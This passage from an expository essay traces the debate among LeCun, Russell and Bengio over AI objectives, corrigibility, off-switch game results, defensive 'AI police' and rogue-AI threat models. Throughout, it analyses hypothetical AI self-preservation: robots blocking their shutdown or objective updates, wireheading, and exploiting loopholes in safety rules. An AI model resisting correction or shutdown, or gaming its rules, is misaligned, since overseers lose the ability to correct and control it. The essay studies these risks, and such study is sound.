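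LeCun called the story "unremarkable". Bad side effects had emerged and the company had dealt with them, for instance by removing the financial incentive to publish clickbait. In his view, this is how any complex society works.

Press reports from the time lend some support to both. Fortune (2018) quoted Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, as saying he was changing the goal he gave his product teams from finding relevant content to "helping you have more meaningful social interactions". Ingram reported for Reuters, in *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'*, that Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the network in the short term. So the company did replace an objective at some immediate cost to itself, as LeCun said. But Zuckerberg also expected the change to be good for the business in the long term, so the episode can't show whether Facebook would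 have corrected an objective that harmed its users but remained profitable.

Russell also compared his argument to externalities, the economic term for harms that a business causes but doesn't pay for. In his terms, an externality is damage to something the objective leaves out. A government can measure and tax air pollution, but a system's manipulation of people's preferences is much harder to measure. Russell therefore advised against using reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because such a system will learn to manipulate them if that raises its reward.

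LeCun had claimed that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anyone had explicitly designed climate change. He argued that people created corporations to make profits, and that fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim, at least for anyone who accepts that climate change is an existential threat. It also weakens the comparison with law, since the companies worked to stop the laws that were supposed to correct their objective. But it doesn't show that machines would behave in the same way, because LeCun's case rested on engineers being able to edit a machine's objective directly, which regulators cannot do with an oil company.

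### What LeCun thought they agreed on

Late in the thread, LeCun listed four points on which he hoped everyone could agree:

- Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives.
- People must therefore be able to update objectives.
- They must update them to correct bad effects whenever these emerge.
- There should be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents educate children.

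He then said the remaining disagreement was about the risk of accidentally building a system that was powerful enough to be an existential threat and had a badly designed, "(somehow) un-modifiable" objective.

The list brings LeCun much closer to Russell, because he concedes in the first point that designers will not foresee everything. Preventing harm then depends almost entirely on being able to update the objective. LeCun's "somehow" suggests that he thought of an objective nobody could change as a strange engineering mistake. Another explanation is that the machine itself might prevent the change, since Bostrom argues that an agent has a reason to protect its present goal.

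### Would a machine let people change its objective?

Suppose the robot expects to make a cup of coffee on each of the next 100 mornings, but its owner plans to switch to tea after the first 50. Its present objective counts only cups of coffee, so preventing the change could gain it up to 50 cups. A robot that plans this way has the same reason to block LeCun's mechanism for adding new terms as it has to disable its off switch. The designer could penalise interference with the mechanism, but would then have to list the ways of interfering.

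Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it doesn't work against such changes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the usual definition, from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues: a corrigible system cooperates with its creators' corrections "despite default incentives for rational agents to resist".

Facebook's feed had no such incentive. As far as anyone knows, the ranking software did not model the engineers who might retrain it, so it could not plan around them. The episode is good evidence that a company can correct software of that kind, but little evidence that it could correct a machine that can predict the correction and act first.

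Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when updating succeeds. In their example, the designers of a content feed care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and value the feed at the sum of its scores on all four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers can easily measure only some of these things, so they tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement quality.

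Suppose, for illustration, that revenue and engagement each start at 1 and the other two scores at 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, all four scores reach 5 and the total rises to 20. The system keeps going because its own objective, which counts only revenue and engagement, has reached just 10 and can still rise. It ends with about 7.1 for each of those two and nothing for the others. Its objective is then at its highest so far, but the designers' total has fallen to about 14, below the starting 16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective for long enough leaves people worse off. The loss has no limit if the neglected scores can fall far enough.

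They also prove that regular updates can solve the problem, which strongly supports LeCun's second and third points. If people keep resetting the objective to whatever they currently care about most, the system can go on improving things for them, provided it doesn't waste resources, change the world faster than people can react, or hinder them from making the updates. LeCun took the last condition for granted, and it is the one Russell's argument calls into question.

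### Russell's alternative: a robot that isn't sure

Russell saw no hope of giving machines the right objective in advance, so he wanted them to treat what people want as uncertain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out the three principles of this approach. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

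In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues had already turned the idea into a small mathematical model. A robot considering an action can go ahead, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for a human to either let it proceed or switch it off. The robot is trying to maximise the value to the human, but doesn't know what that value is.

Suppose the coffee robot is considering a shortcut across the garden. It estimates a 0.7 probability that the shortcut would please the owner, worth +1, and a 0.3 probability that it would ruin something the owner cares about, worth −1. Going ahead yields 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, and switching itself off yields 0. If the robot waits, an informed owner will allow the shortcut in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so waiting yields 0.7 on average. The robot therefore does best by letting the owner switch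 it off, even without a written penalty for disabling people or locking doors.

This works because the owner's decision carries information. If the owner switched the robot off at random 30 per cent of the time, waiting would yield only 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the robot would do better to go ahead. The human in Russell's original coffee example was a hazard of this kind, no different from a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, the robot never loses by waiting, and that it gains whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

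People make mistakes, though. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, waiting yields 0.7 − e, so the robot waits only if e is below 0.3. With these stakes, the robot defers as long as the owner is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

| Robot's estimate that the action is good | Value of going ahead | Value of waiting, if the owner never errs | Owner's error rate above which the robot stops deferring |
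|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.70 | 30% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |

The bottom row is the standard model, in which the robot is certain of its objective. It gains nothing by asking, and any chance of human error gives it a reason to disable the switch. Disabling the switch is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give its passenger an off switch. But the table shows that the incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

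### Where the off-switch game falls short

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged several limits. The game consists of one decision, and the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot that could learn about its owner in other ways might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. Uncertainty also makes a robot less useful, so designers can't simply maximize it. Later work showed that the result also depends on asking having no downside. In the garden example, the robot gains 0.3 by waiting, so it would go ahead without asking if the delay reduced its payoff by more than that.

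*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any beliefs the robot might hold and any pattern of human irrationality, and found that five statistics determine what the robot does. The more general model still doesn't ensure that the robot's beliefs are sensible.

Carey's main objection is that the robot's model of what the human values may be wrong. In his example, the robot has a 10 per cent chance of having a sign error in that model, so it mistakes a large harm for a large benefit. In half of those cases the error matters, and the robot ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50. The most that anyone can gain in this game is 2, so a 5 per cent chance of losing 50 makes the robot not worth running. The robot is as uncertain as the theory requires, but the possibilities it considers don't include the right answer. Carey points out that people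 want an off switch for exactly this situation, when everything else has failed. In his model, hard-wiring the robot to obey the switch solves the problem until the robot finds a way around the switch.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) shows that trouble can arise without any bug. In its example, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If there is more than about a 1.2 per cent chance that Alice's answer is misleading, perhaps because Rob misheard her or because she doesn't know what she wants, the advantage of asking disappears and Rob books without asking.

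That may be harmless with hotels, but Neth also imagines Rob being equally sure about a climate plan that would permanently turn the sky orange. Whether Rob asks first depends on its starting beliefs, and Neth suspects that designers would find these as hard to get right as the objective. If so, Russell's approach has moved the problem from the objective to the robot's starting beliefs. It may still have reduced the problem, since a robot with roughly sensible doubts will often ask, while a robot with a fixed objective has no reason to. Neth accepts that machines might defer most of the time, but says this is not enough for an approach presented as provably safe.

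*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell himself co-wrote, identifies another gap. It drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The assistant can see whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system the computer runs. If the assistant always asks first, the average payoff is 1. If it runs the old-style code without asking, and asks only about the new-style code, which could crash the computer, the average payoff is 1.75. So a perfectly helpful assistant with a perfectly rational user will sometimes bypass the off switch, and the user is better off on average. The paper also identifies cases in which giving the human more information makes the machine defer less.

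Watching people doesn't always reveal their goals either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that when an action makes sense under two different goals, a robot that interprets it only as the best way to reach a goal can't become certain which goal the person has. For example, a robot that sees its owner fill the kettle still doesn't know whether to fetch coffee or tea.

### What the two men left unanswered

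LeCun agreed that designers will choose bad objectives, but said they will then change them. He never replied directly to the fossil-fuel example, in which the people who wanted a correction faced an opponent able to resist it.

Russell did not respond to LeCun's point that engineers can edit a machine far more easily than a society can reform a company. In the thread he only sketched his alternative, advising designers to build systems that leave alone any part of the world whose value is unclear. He didn't explain how designers would make a machine uncertain about the right things. Bengio said he liked the approach, and LeCun didn't comment on it.

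Nobody asked LeCun directly whether a capable planner would let people edit its objective. Bengio came closest when he suggested that future systems might outwit people's attempts to set their objectives. LeCun replied that people could then build equally powerful AI systems to set those objectives.

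## Could other machines stop one that goes wrong?

LeCun meant two of his five replies to the coffee example as backstops in case simple safeguard terms failed, which he thought unlikely. He wrote in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* that even a super-intelligent machine has to obey physics, and that its size and needs would expose it to physical attack. The attacker would not have to be clever, since a virus can kill a person. People could also build a second machine whose only job was to neutralise the first. With similar computing resources, he argued, the second machine would "win every time", because specialised machines always beat general ones.

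### Protector robots

Zador similarly thought people might build "protector robots" whose sole objective would be to prevent other robots from killing humans. He assumed that they would be at least as well armed as the coffee robots. In the coffee errand calculation, protectors raise q, the probability that a robot that attacks a human is defeated.

Russell called this "frankly terrifying" and supposed that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. Bengio spelled out the comparison that Russell had left implicit, and inferred that defensive robots could leave people worse off because they would carry weapons and might be misaligned too.

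LeCun objected to Bengio's description of the defenders as military robots. He thought of them as police with jurisdiction over "strictly AI systems, not humans".

The police comparison addresses part of Bengio's worry, since a machine allowed to act only against other machines should be less dangerous than a soldier. But that limit is another safeguard term that somebody has to write or train correctly. Russell's coffee argument also applies to the protector, which can't prevent killings while it is switched off and so has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If its objective counts only killings, it won't intervene when the coffee robot locks the kitchen door.

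### The forger and the police

LeCun compared the AI systems that would set other machines' objectives to "the discriminator in GANs". A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks that compete during training. The generator turns random numbers into outputs such as pictures of faces. The discriminator receives a mix of real photographs and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell them apart and the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as real.

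Bengio knew the design well because he had helped invent it. *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which he co-wrote with Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), compares the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The design is attractive for LeCun's purpose because nobody has to write down what makes a face look real. The discriminator learns this from examples and gets better at detecting fakes as the generator improves.

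Bengio replied that learned judges of this kind tend to be biased, or systematically wrong. He pointed to actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning, where an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward will follow. Because the critic is biased, he said, engineers use its prediction as a baseline rather than as the actor's objective. The actor then learns from the difference between the reward it gets and the reward the critic predicted.

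Suppose the coffee robot earns 7 points by taking the stairs and 5 by taking the lift, and the critic wrongly expects 8. The robot then records −1 for the stairs and −3 for the lift, and the stairs still come out two points ahead. The critic's error makes learning noisier but doesn't change which action is better. If the robot were trying to maximise the critic's own estimates, it would choose whatever the critic overrated most. (Some actor-critic methods do train the actor on the critic's estimates, but they keep correcting the critic with real rewards.)

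Bengio's other point was that a generator trained against a fixed discriminator eventually produces only one kind of output. To see why, suppose half of all genuine banknotes are fives and half are tens, and a forger makes perfect copies of both. The police see as many forged notes as real ones and can judge a note only by its denomination. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that the best estimate of the probability that an item is real is its share among real items, divided by the sum of its shares among real and forged items. If 30 per cent of the forger's notes are fives, the estimated probability that a five is real is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.3), or about 0.63.

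| What the forger prints | Police score for a five | Police score for a ten | Forger's best move if the scores never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% fives, 70% tens | 0.63 | 0.42 | Print only fives |
| Only fives | 0.33 | 1.00 | Print only tens |
| Half of each | 0.50 | 0.50 | Nothing to gain by changing |

Police who stop learning at the top row will face a large number of fives. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) gives the same explanation for GANs. Against a given discriminator, the generator does best by turning every input into the single output that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. Researchers call this mode collapse. One remedy Bengio mentioned is to reward the generator for variety as well.

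By the same logic, an AI that set another machine's objective and then stopped learning would push that machine towards whatever behaviour the AI overrated. LeCun could have replied that his objective-setter would keep learning, as discriminators do. He did not answer the point in the preserved thread, where his later comments deal with Russell.

Continued learning would have been a partial answer, because mode collapse also occurs in GANs whose discriminators keep learning. Engineers have reduced it by letting the discriminator compare each picture with others from the same batch, so that it can detect when they are too alike. LeCun expected practical fixes of this kind. But a discriminator has a supply of genuine photographs to learn from, and misclassifying a fake during training does no harm. An AI that sets objectives has no comparable stock of correct answers about what people want,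 and its mistakes could do damage before anyone corrects them. Bengio concluded only that there was much more research to do, and said that research challenges did not frighten him.

### Good people with better AI

By 2023, LeCun was making a broader version of the argument. Before the Munk debate, Rudyard Griffiths asked him in an interview for The Hub, a Canadian outlet, about people who might use AI to do horrible things. LeCun said that both this danger and countermeasures to it were as old as technology. He argued that if bad actors had powerful AI, good people, "who are considerably more numerous and well-funded", would have more powerful AI. His example was social media, where companies already relied heavily on AI to take down terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

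He went further in a 2024 conversation, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said many groups would build intelligent systems, and if one system went rogue, people could use the good ones against it: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". When Fridman asked about an AI persuasive enough to serve as a weapon, LeCun imagined Vladimir Putin using one to sway American voters. He said it would never reach them because it would have to talk to their AI assistants first, which would be at least as smart and would throw the message away as a spam filter does.

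The argument also supports releasing powerful models openly, as LeCun's employer, Meta, was then doing. If most people are good, giving everyone AI strengthens the defence. VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash* reported that Bengio challenged LeCun on the risks of open-source AI in their Facebook exchange in October 2023.

But LeCun had shifted from machines that go wrong to people who mean harm. Nobody in Russell's coffee example is a bad actor, and having more good people than bad ones doesn't help if the dangerous machine belongs to a good person. Bengio made this his first objection in a July 2024 blog post, *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, where he argued that an owner's goodwill may not be enough to make an AI behave morally, because of instrumental goals. The funding advantage could even work against the defenders, because a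 system that goes wrong may also be the most powerful one if it belongs to the best-funded laboratory.

### When attack is easier than defence

Bengio had already accepted part of LeCun's case in his mid-2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, where he agreed that a large and diverse set of safe AIs should help people counter a rogue AI of comparable intelligence. He wanted more research on such defences, but insisted that the defending AIs first be made safe and doubted that they would be enough on their own.

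The same post includes an exercise that shows how much depends on defence. Readers supply four probabilities:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: someone will then deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- C: someone will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: existing defences will prevent a catastrophe anyway.

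The overall risk is A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D). For illustration, if A, B and C are all 0.5, the risk is 3.75 per cent when D is 0.9 and 0.375 per cent when D is 0.99. LeCun in effect puts D close to 1, and he would add that defences will improve as AI does.

A reasonable value for D depends on the kind of attack. LeCun's examples are spam and hate speech, where each failure does limited damage and the defender can learn from it. If a defence stops 99 per cent of attacks, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 per cent. A 99 per cent success rate would be excellent for a spam filter, but terrible if a single successful attack could kill millions of people.

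Bengio's 2024 post focused on deadlier attacks. He wrote that it was not at all certain that a majority of good AIs would defeat a minority of rogue ones, because the outcome depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and a rogue AI could choose the method that most favours the attacker. His main example was biological weapons, which an attacker can develop in secret and release all at once, before the defender has found a cure.

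LeCun had told Fridman a few months earlier that nobody uses biological weapons, because even countries mostly have no idea how to protect their own populations from them. Bengio agreed that this is the main deterrent, but pointed out that it works only on attackers who can catch the disease. It should still restrain most human attackers, but not an AI bent on eliminating humanity. The two men had also drawn opposite lessons from viruses. LeCun cited them in 2019 to show that something stupid could destroy a clever machine, while Bengio's FAQ used them to show that an AI could be catastrophic without surpassing people at everything.

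The balance is harder to judge in computer security. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, expects AI to ease the shortage of human experts, which has been the main limit on what cyberattacks achieve. Defenders are short of experts too, so AI should also help them. Bengio warned in his FAQ that current defences are designed for one carefully written piece of malicious code at a time and might not cope with many different pieces launched at once.

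### Equal resources and trustworthy defenders

LeCun's claim that specialised machines always beat general ones is plausible when both have to do the same task. A chess program will beat a general-purpose planner at chess. But a rogue machine doesn't have to keep to the task its opponent specialises in. A defender that is very good at finding malicious code may be useless against a machine that pays people to act for it. The defender would have to become fairly general itself to cover everything a general machine might try.

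Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), written for the American research organisation RAND, considers a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread through computer networks and delete a rogue system wherever it found one. The hunter could have whole data centres, while the rogue would have to use whatever computing power it could find on machines it had broken into. This is a more favourable assumption about resources than LeCun's own condition required.

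Vermeer was less sure that people could trust the hunter. It would have to be strong enough to defeat the rogue while remaining under human control or sharing human aims. He thought these requirements might be incompatible, because the hunter might need the rogue's independence to win, and that independence might make it a second rogue. This is close to Bengio's 2019 inference, except that Vermeer suggested extra computing power might make up for the constraints on the hunter.

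Defenders may also fail for the same reasons as the machines they are supposed to stop. Suppose a powerful system and its defender each have a 1 per cent chance of being dangerously misaligned. If the failures are independent, both will go wrong in one case in 10,000. But if half of each machine's risk comes from a flaw in training methods that the two share, both will go wrong in about one case in 200. The defender then only halves the risk, which is far from the near-certain protection that LeCun promised.

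Vermeer's paper is also relevant to LeCun's point about physical attack. It deals with an AI that has already copied itself around the world, and leaves aside local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Those measures would suit the single vulnerable machine LeCun seems to have had in mind. The physical options against a system that has spread look poor. Vermeer considered high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics. Covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take roughly 150 explosions, which might not disable equipment inside buildings and would wreck power grids that people need. Other nuclear powers might also mistake them for an attack. Shutting down the internet would be extremely difficult and would at best slow the AI down.

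He thought AI tools were more likely to work than either of these, though still highly speculative, and concluded that prevention mattered most. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) is closer to LeCun's view, arguing that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention.

### Time to respond

Even a strong and trustworthy defender has to exist before the attack. LeCun expects one will, because he thinks progress will be continuous and breakthroughs will spread quickly. He told Fridman that others had taken only three months, without detailed information, to reproduce AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. In his view, this quick spread stops any one system from getting far ahead.

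Bengio doubted in 2019 that there would be time to respond. In his last message in the thread, he wrote that smarter agents find it easier to exploit a misaligned objective and do more damage when they succeed, which leaves little warning. His FAQ described the case that worried him most, in which someone finds a better algorithm, runs it on the huge computing resources that already exist, and gets a system well above all the others. Three months, though quick for copying a Go program, would be a long time to wait for a system that could match that one. Bengio agreed that society has a chance to adapt if progress is slow enough, so the disagreement here is largely about how suddenly capabilities will grow.

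Defenders also need time to find out what is happening. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who or what was behind the attack. Vermeer recommended that governments agree on plans before any crisis, since a country acting alone at short notice would probably fail.

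In 2023, Bengio proposed that neutral international organisations control the most powerful AI. He suggested that such an organisation might design a safe superhuman AI to help protect people if someone created a rogue AI despite treaties and regulation. This resembles LeCun's second machine, but Bengio wanted proof of its safety first and would not have let everyone own one.

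## Why did Bengio move from mediator to opponent?

Bengio used to reassure people about AI in interviews. Knight (2016) asked him in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* whether an AI might start improving itself and become hard to control. Bengio replied that nobody built AI that way, and that machines improved very slowly, from millions of examples, and only in specialised ways. He was more worried about military misuse, manipulative advertising and people losing their jobs.

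His view had changed little by 2018, when he said he wasn't concerned about a runaway superintelligence. He considered it unrealistic given how people built AI, and said such fears might distract from killer robots and political advertising. He wouldn't guess when AI would reach human level, except to say it wouldn't be in the next few years. Slashdot's *Yoshua Bengio, a Grand Master of Modern AI, is Worried About Its Future* reproduces part of an interview he gave MIT Technology Review that November, in which he said that AI research tends to concentrate power because the best students go to the companies with the most money and data. He said this concentration is dangerous even in a democracy.

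### The mediator of 2019

Bengio entered the 2019 thread closer to LeCun than to Russell, because he thought human-level AI was far off and takeover scenarios unrealistic. He told LeCun they were both trying to say that the real issues were "quite different from the terminator scenarios" in the media. He also agreed that people have much more control over machines than over other people. When the commenter Yuri Barzov asked whether anyone knew enough to build a fault-proof, friendly superintelligence, Bengio said no. But he thought such machines were not coming soon and that researchers had ideas that might or might not lead to solutions.

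Bengio summarised the argument fairly enough for both camps to work with. Zador agreed with much of the summary, and LeCun corrected two points. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio's own worries were mostly about people. He pointed out that companies had lied to sell cigarettes and oil, and feared that AI would put more power in the hands of a single person or organisation, which could happen without superintelligence. He suggested fining companies that hurt the common good even when they break no law, and preventing any person, company or AI from becoming too powerful.

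Bengio's last message was the first sign of a serious disagreement with LeCun, who had just proposed that people correct objectives whenever bad effects emerge. Bengio accepted this but observed that it had worked while the agents were weak humans, whose mistakes did limited, local damage. He warned that more powerful agents leave little time to react. He was thinking mainly of large companies and some governments, and mentioned AI systems only as a future possibility.

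### What ChatGPT changed

Bengio had also read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book about keeping control of AI. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from August 2023, he recalled understanding the book's arguments intellectually without taking in what they meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, so he carried on with his research, "somehow looking the other way".

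OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to it, according to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. He first looked for its failures and found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still poor at deliberate, or "system 2", reasoning. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it did. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its designers had probably changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and trained it for longer or on more and better data.

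This alarmed him partly because he had spent over two years researching how to give large neural networks the system 2 abilities they lacked. If scale alone had achieved so much, and he and others were already working on the missing part, the rest might not take long. He gave The Hub the same two reasons before the Munk debate, saying the advances that changed his mind "were not even scientific advances".

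In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio also said he had not taken the safety arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. He thought emotion had influenced his earlier view too, because researchers find it painful to believe that their work could be destructive and so take comfort in reassuring arguments, as he had. He added that biases probably still affected his thinking. All this helps explain why he changed his mind when he did, but LeCun could fairly object that concern for one's family is not evidence about AI, and it can't show that Bengio was right.

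LeCun did not draw the same conclusion from these products. He told The Hub that researchers had been surprised two or three years earlier, and that progress had been fairly continuous. He also thought large language models lacked essential components, so he saw their success as weaker evidence that human-level intelligence was close.

### How much sooner, and how much likelier?

Bengio's clearest change was in his estimate of when superhuman AI would arrive. In the FAQ he published two days after the Munk debate, he wrote that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to shorten his forecast for superhuman intelligence from 20–100 years to 5–20 years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval. In August he gave the same 5–20 year range for human-level AI, with 90 per cent confidence. The early end of his range had moved from about 2043 to 2028.

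The intervals look too narrow given his other remarks. A 95 per cent interval allows at most a 5 per cent chance that superhuman AI takes longer than 20 years. But he told The Hub that he didn't really know when it would arrive, and that the missing ingredients might take decades to find. He said he would be worried even if it were 20 years away, because people had spent decades doing little about climate change.

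He gave no probability of catastrophe in these posts. But in the formula from his FAQ, a shorter timeline raises the estimate even if his views about machines stay the same. The first term, A, is the chance that people will know how to build an affordable superhuman AI within ten years. With the earlier illustrative values for the other terms (0.5, 0.5 and 0.9), raising A from 0.05 to 0.5 raises the risk from about 0.4 per cent to nearly 4 per cent. Some of that increase only means the danger would come sooner, since A would eventually be high on a slow timeline too. The long-run risk grows only if faster progress leaves people less prepared, which Bengio thought it would, because laws and treaties take years or decades.

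He also changed his mind about how much certainty to demand. In 2019 he had suggested that LeCun and Russell might simply differ over what odds were acceptable, but by 2023 he sided with Russell. In his August essay he recalled that the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed in 1939 about what caution required when a nuclear chain reaction seemed possible but unlikely. Fermi put the odds at 10 per cent and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions. Bengio thought Fermi's approach suited scientific claims and Szilard's suited decisions. When he and LeCun argued on Facebook that October, he wrote that the issue was prudence, not belief in particular scenarios.

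In his July 2024 essay, Bengio addressed the objection that this kind of reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice to avoid a tiny chance of extinction. He replied that the chance was not tiny, citing a survey in which the median AI researcher put the probability of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. That is 50 times the one-in-a-thousand failure rate in his 2019 illustration. The survey measures researchers' intuitions, though, and he trusted it only "to some extent", much as he would economists' long-term predictions.

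### Old arguments and new mechanisms

Much of Bengio's 2023 case was already in the thread, though not always as his own opinion. He first stated it in detail in a May 2023 post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*.

| Argument | Bengio in 2019 | Bengio in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| One person could unleash a dangerous AI | Asked how anyone could guarantee that nobody would | Called this the simplest scenario to understand |
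| Powerful agents exploit gaps in their objectives | Worried mainly about companies and governments | Expected the same of AI smarter than any company |
| Machines adopt subgoals such as self-preservation | Summarised this as Russell's view | Argued for it himself |
| A machine could seize control of its own reward | Did not raise it | Gave it as a source of self-preservation |
| Competition favours more autonomous AI | Did not raise it | Gave it as a further route to rogue AI |

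The May post starts from the premise that brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build a machine that learns as well as they do. Such a machine would overtake them because it could run many copies and pool what they learned. If it also pursued its own goals, and those did not include human well-being, it could do catastrophic harm. Bengio conceded that this shows only that a rogue AI could exist. He then gave reasons someone might build one, starting with "genocidal humans", people moved by hatred, a cult or a psychotic episode. This sidesteps LeCun's 2019 reply that only a fool would leave out the safeguards, because a person who wants a massacre would leave them out on purpose.

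*Wireheading* is when a machine takes control of its own reward. The name comes from experiments in which an animal presses a lever that sends current to the pleasure centres of its brain, and keeps pressing until it starves. Suppose the coffee robot's score is a number in its memory, and the robot is built to make that number as large as possible. Making a cup of coffee adds 1, disabling a person subtracts 10, and the robot learns that it can overwrite the number with a million. The penalty for disabling a person is now trivial, and the robot has a strong reason to stop anyone from correcting the number or switching the robot off. But a robot that wanted coffee rather than a high score would gain nothing by changing the number. The likelihood of wireheading therefore depends on Turner's question of whether a trained system comes to value its reward at all.

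Zador and LeCun had argued in their essay that machines were safer than animals because machines never went through natural selection. Bengio's argument about competition was in effect a reply that a kind of selection was now under way. Thousands of developers make small changes to AI systems, and others copy whatever works best, which he expected to favour more powerful and independent systems. This argument is weaker than the one about malicious people, because customers also do some of the selecting, and few would knowingly buy an assistant that resisted being switched off. It is more convincing for behaviour that buyers can't see, such as deception.

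By 2023 he also had a partial answer to LeCun's best objection in the thread, that almost no AI system was autonomous. Auto-GPT, an early language agent built on ChatGPT, could already act on the internet to pursue a user's goal. Bengio said this was not yet dangerous because ChatGPT was not smarter than people. But Auto-GPT showed how easily someone could turn a system that only answered questions into an agent.

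### Would companies build only safe machines?

LeCun told The Hub that there is no incentive to build dangerous machines, because people won't want them. If it proved impossible to make AI safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". He compared this to the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers considered in the 1950s and abandoned as too dangerous.

In the FAQ, Bengio answered a nearly identical claim without saying whose it was. He argued that people can be greedy, malicious or mistaken, and may not realise that a system is unsafe. He cited the first atomic bomb test in 1945, which went ahead despite uncertainty about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. The two examples suggest that what people stand to gain matters, since nobody needed a nuclear car but the bomb promised a decisive advantage in a war. Advanced AI looks more like the bomb, because companies and armed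 forces are competing to build it.

In the 2024 essay, Bengio argued that companies have good reason to build safe AI only when safety and profit coincide. They did not coincide for fossil fuels or for thalidomide, a drug that caused terrible side effects. He argued that uncertainty makes the problem worse because it lets developers convince themselves that they will find a solution in time.

LeCun had used laws as a model for controlling machines, and Bengio replied that lawyers find loopholes. He described an AI with a main goal, G, and a safety specification, S, written in ordinary language and therefore incomplete. If the AI can easily achieve G while respecting every reasonable reading of S, there is no problem. If it can't, it will search for a reading that lets it achieve G.

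For the coffee robot, G might be to deliver the cup within five minutes, and S might be "do not touch or threaten anyone". When the hall is empty, the robot walks through. When the hall is full of guests, it could wait and miss the deadline, or push through and break the rule. It could also set off the fire alarm, which would clear the hall without touching or threatening anyone. This is the same problem as the locked door, but Bengio also predicts that it should appear mainly when the task is hard to do within the rules, so a designer who tests the robot in an empty hall will not find it.

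LeCun would presumably add a rule about fire alarms. Bengio noted that people do patch laws in this way when companies find loopholes, but he doubted that they would get many attempts with an AI smarter than the best legal team. He also addressed LeCun's claim that machines are easier to correct than people because engineers can edit their objectives. Russell had left this claim unanswered, and Bengio had largely accepted it in 2019. He now wrote that engineers of deep-learning systems design how the system learns, not its behaviour directly, and that what it learns is so complex and opaque that they struggle to rule out unwanted intentions. This is a good reply for today's training methods, but it has less force against the kind of machine LeCun wants to build, whose objective engineers can write and inspect.

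### Is it too early to study the danger?

LeCun compared demands for safe human-level AI to asking for safe turbojets in 1930, before anyone had built one. Responding to a version of this argument that used the Wright brothers, Bengio admitted he "used to think exactly like this". With over 100 million people using ChatGPT, he thought AI was well past that stage, and its faults gave researchers a fair idea of what to work on. He added that some precautions, such as licensing, audits and tests for dangerous abilities, don't require knowing the final design.

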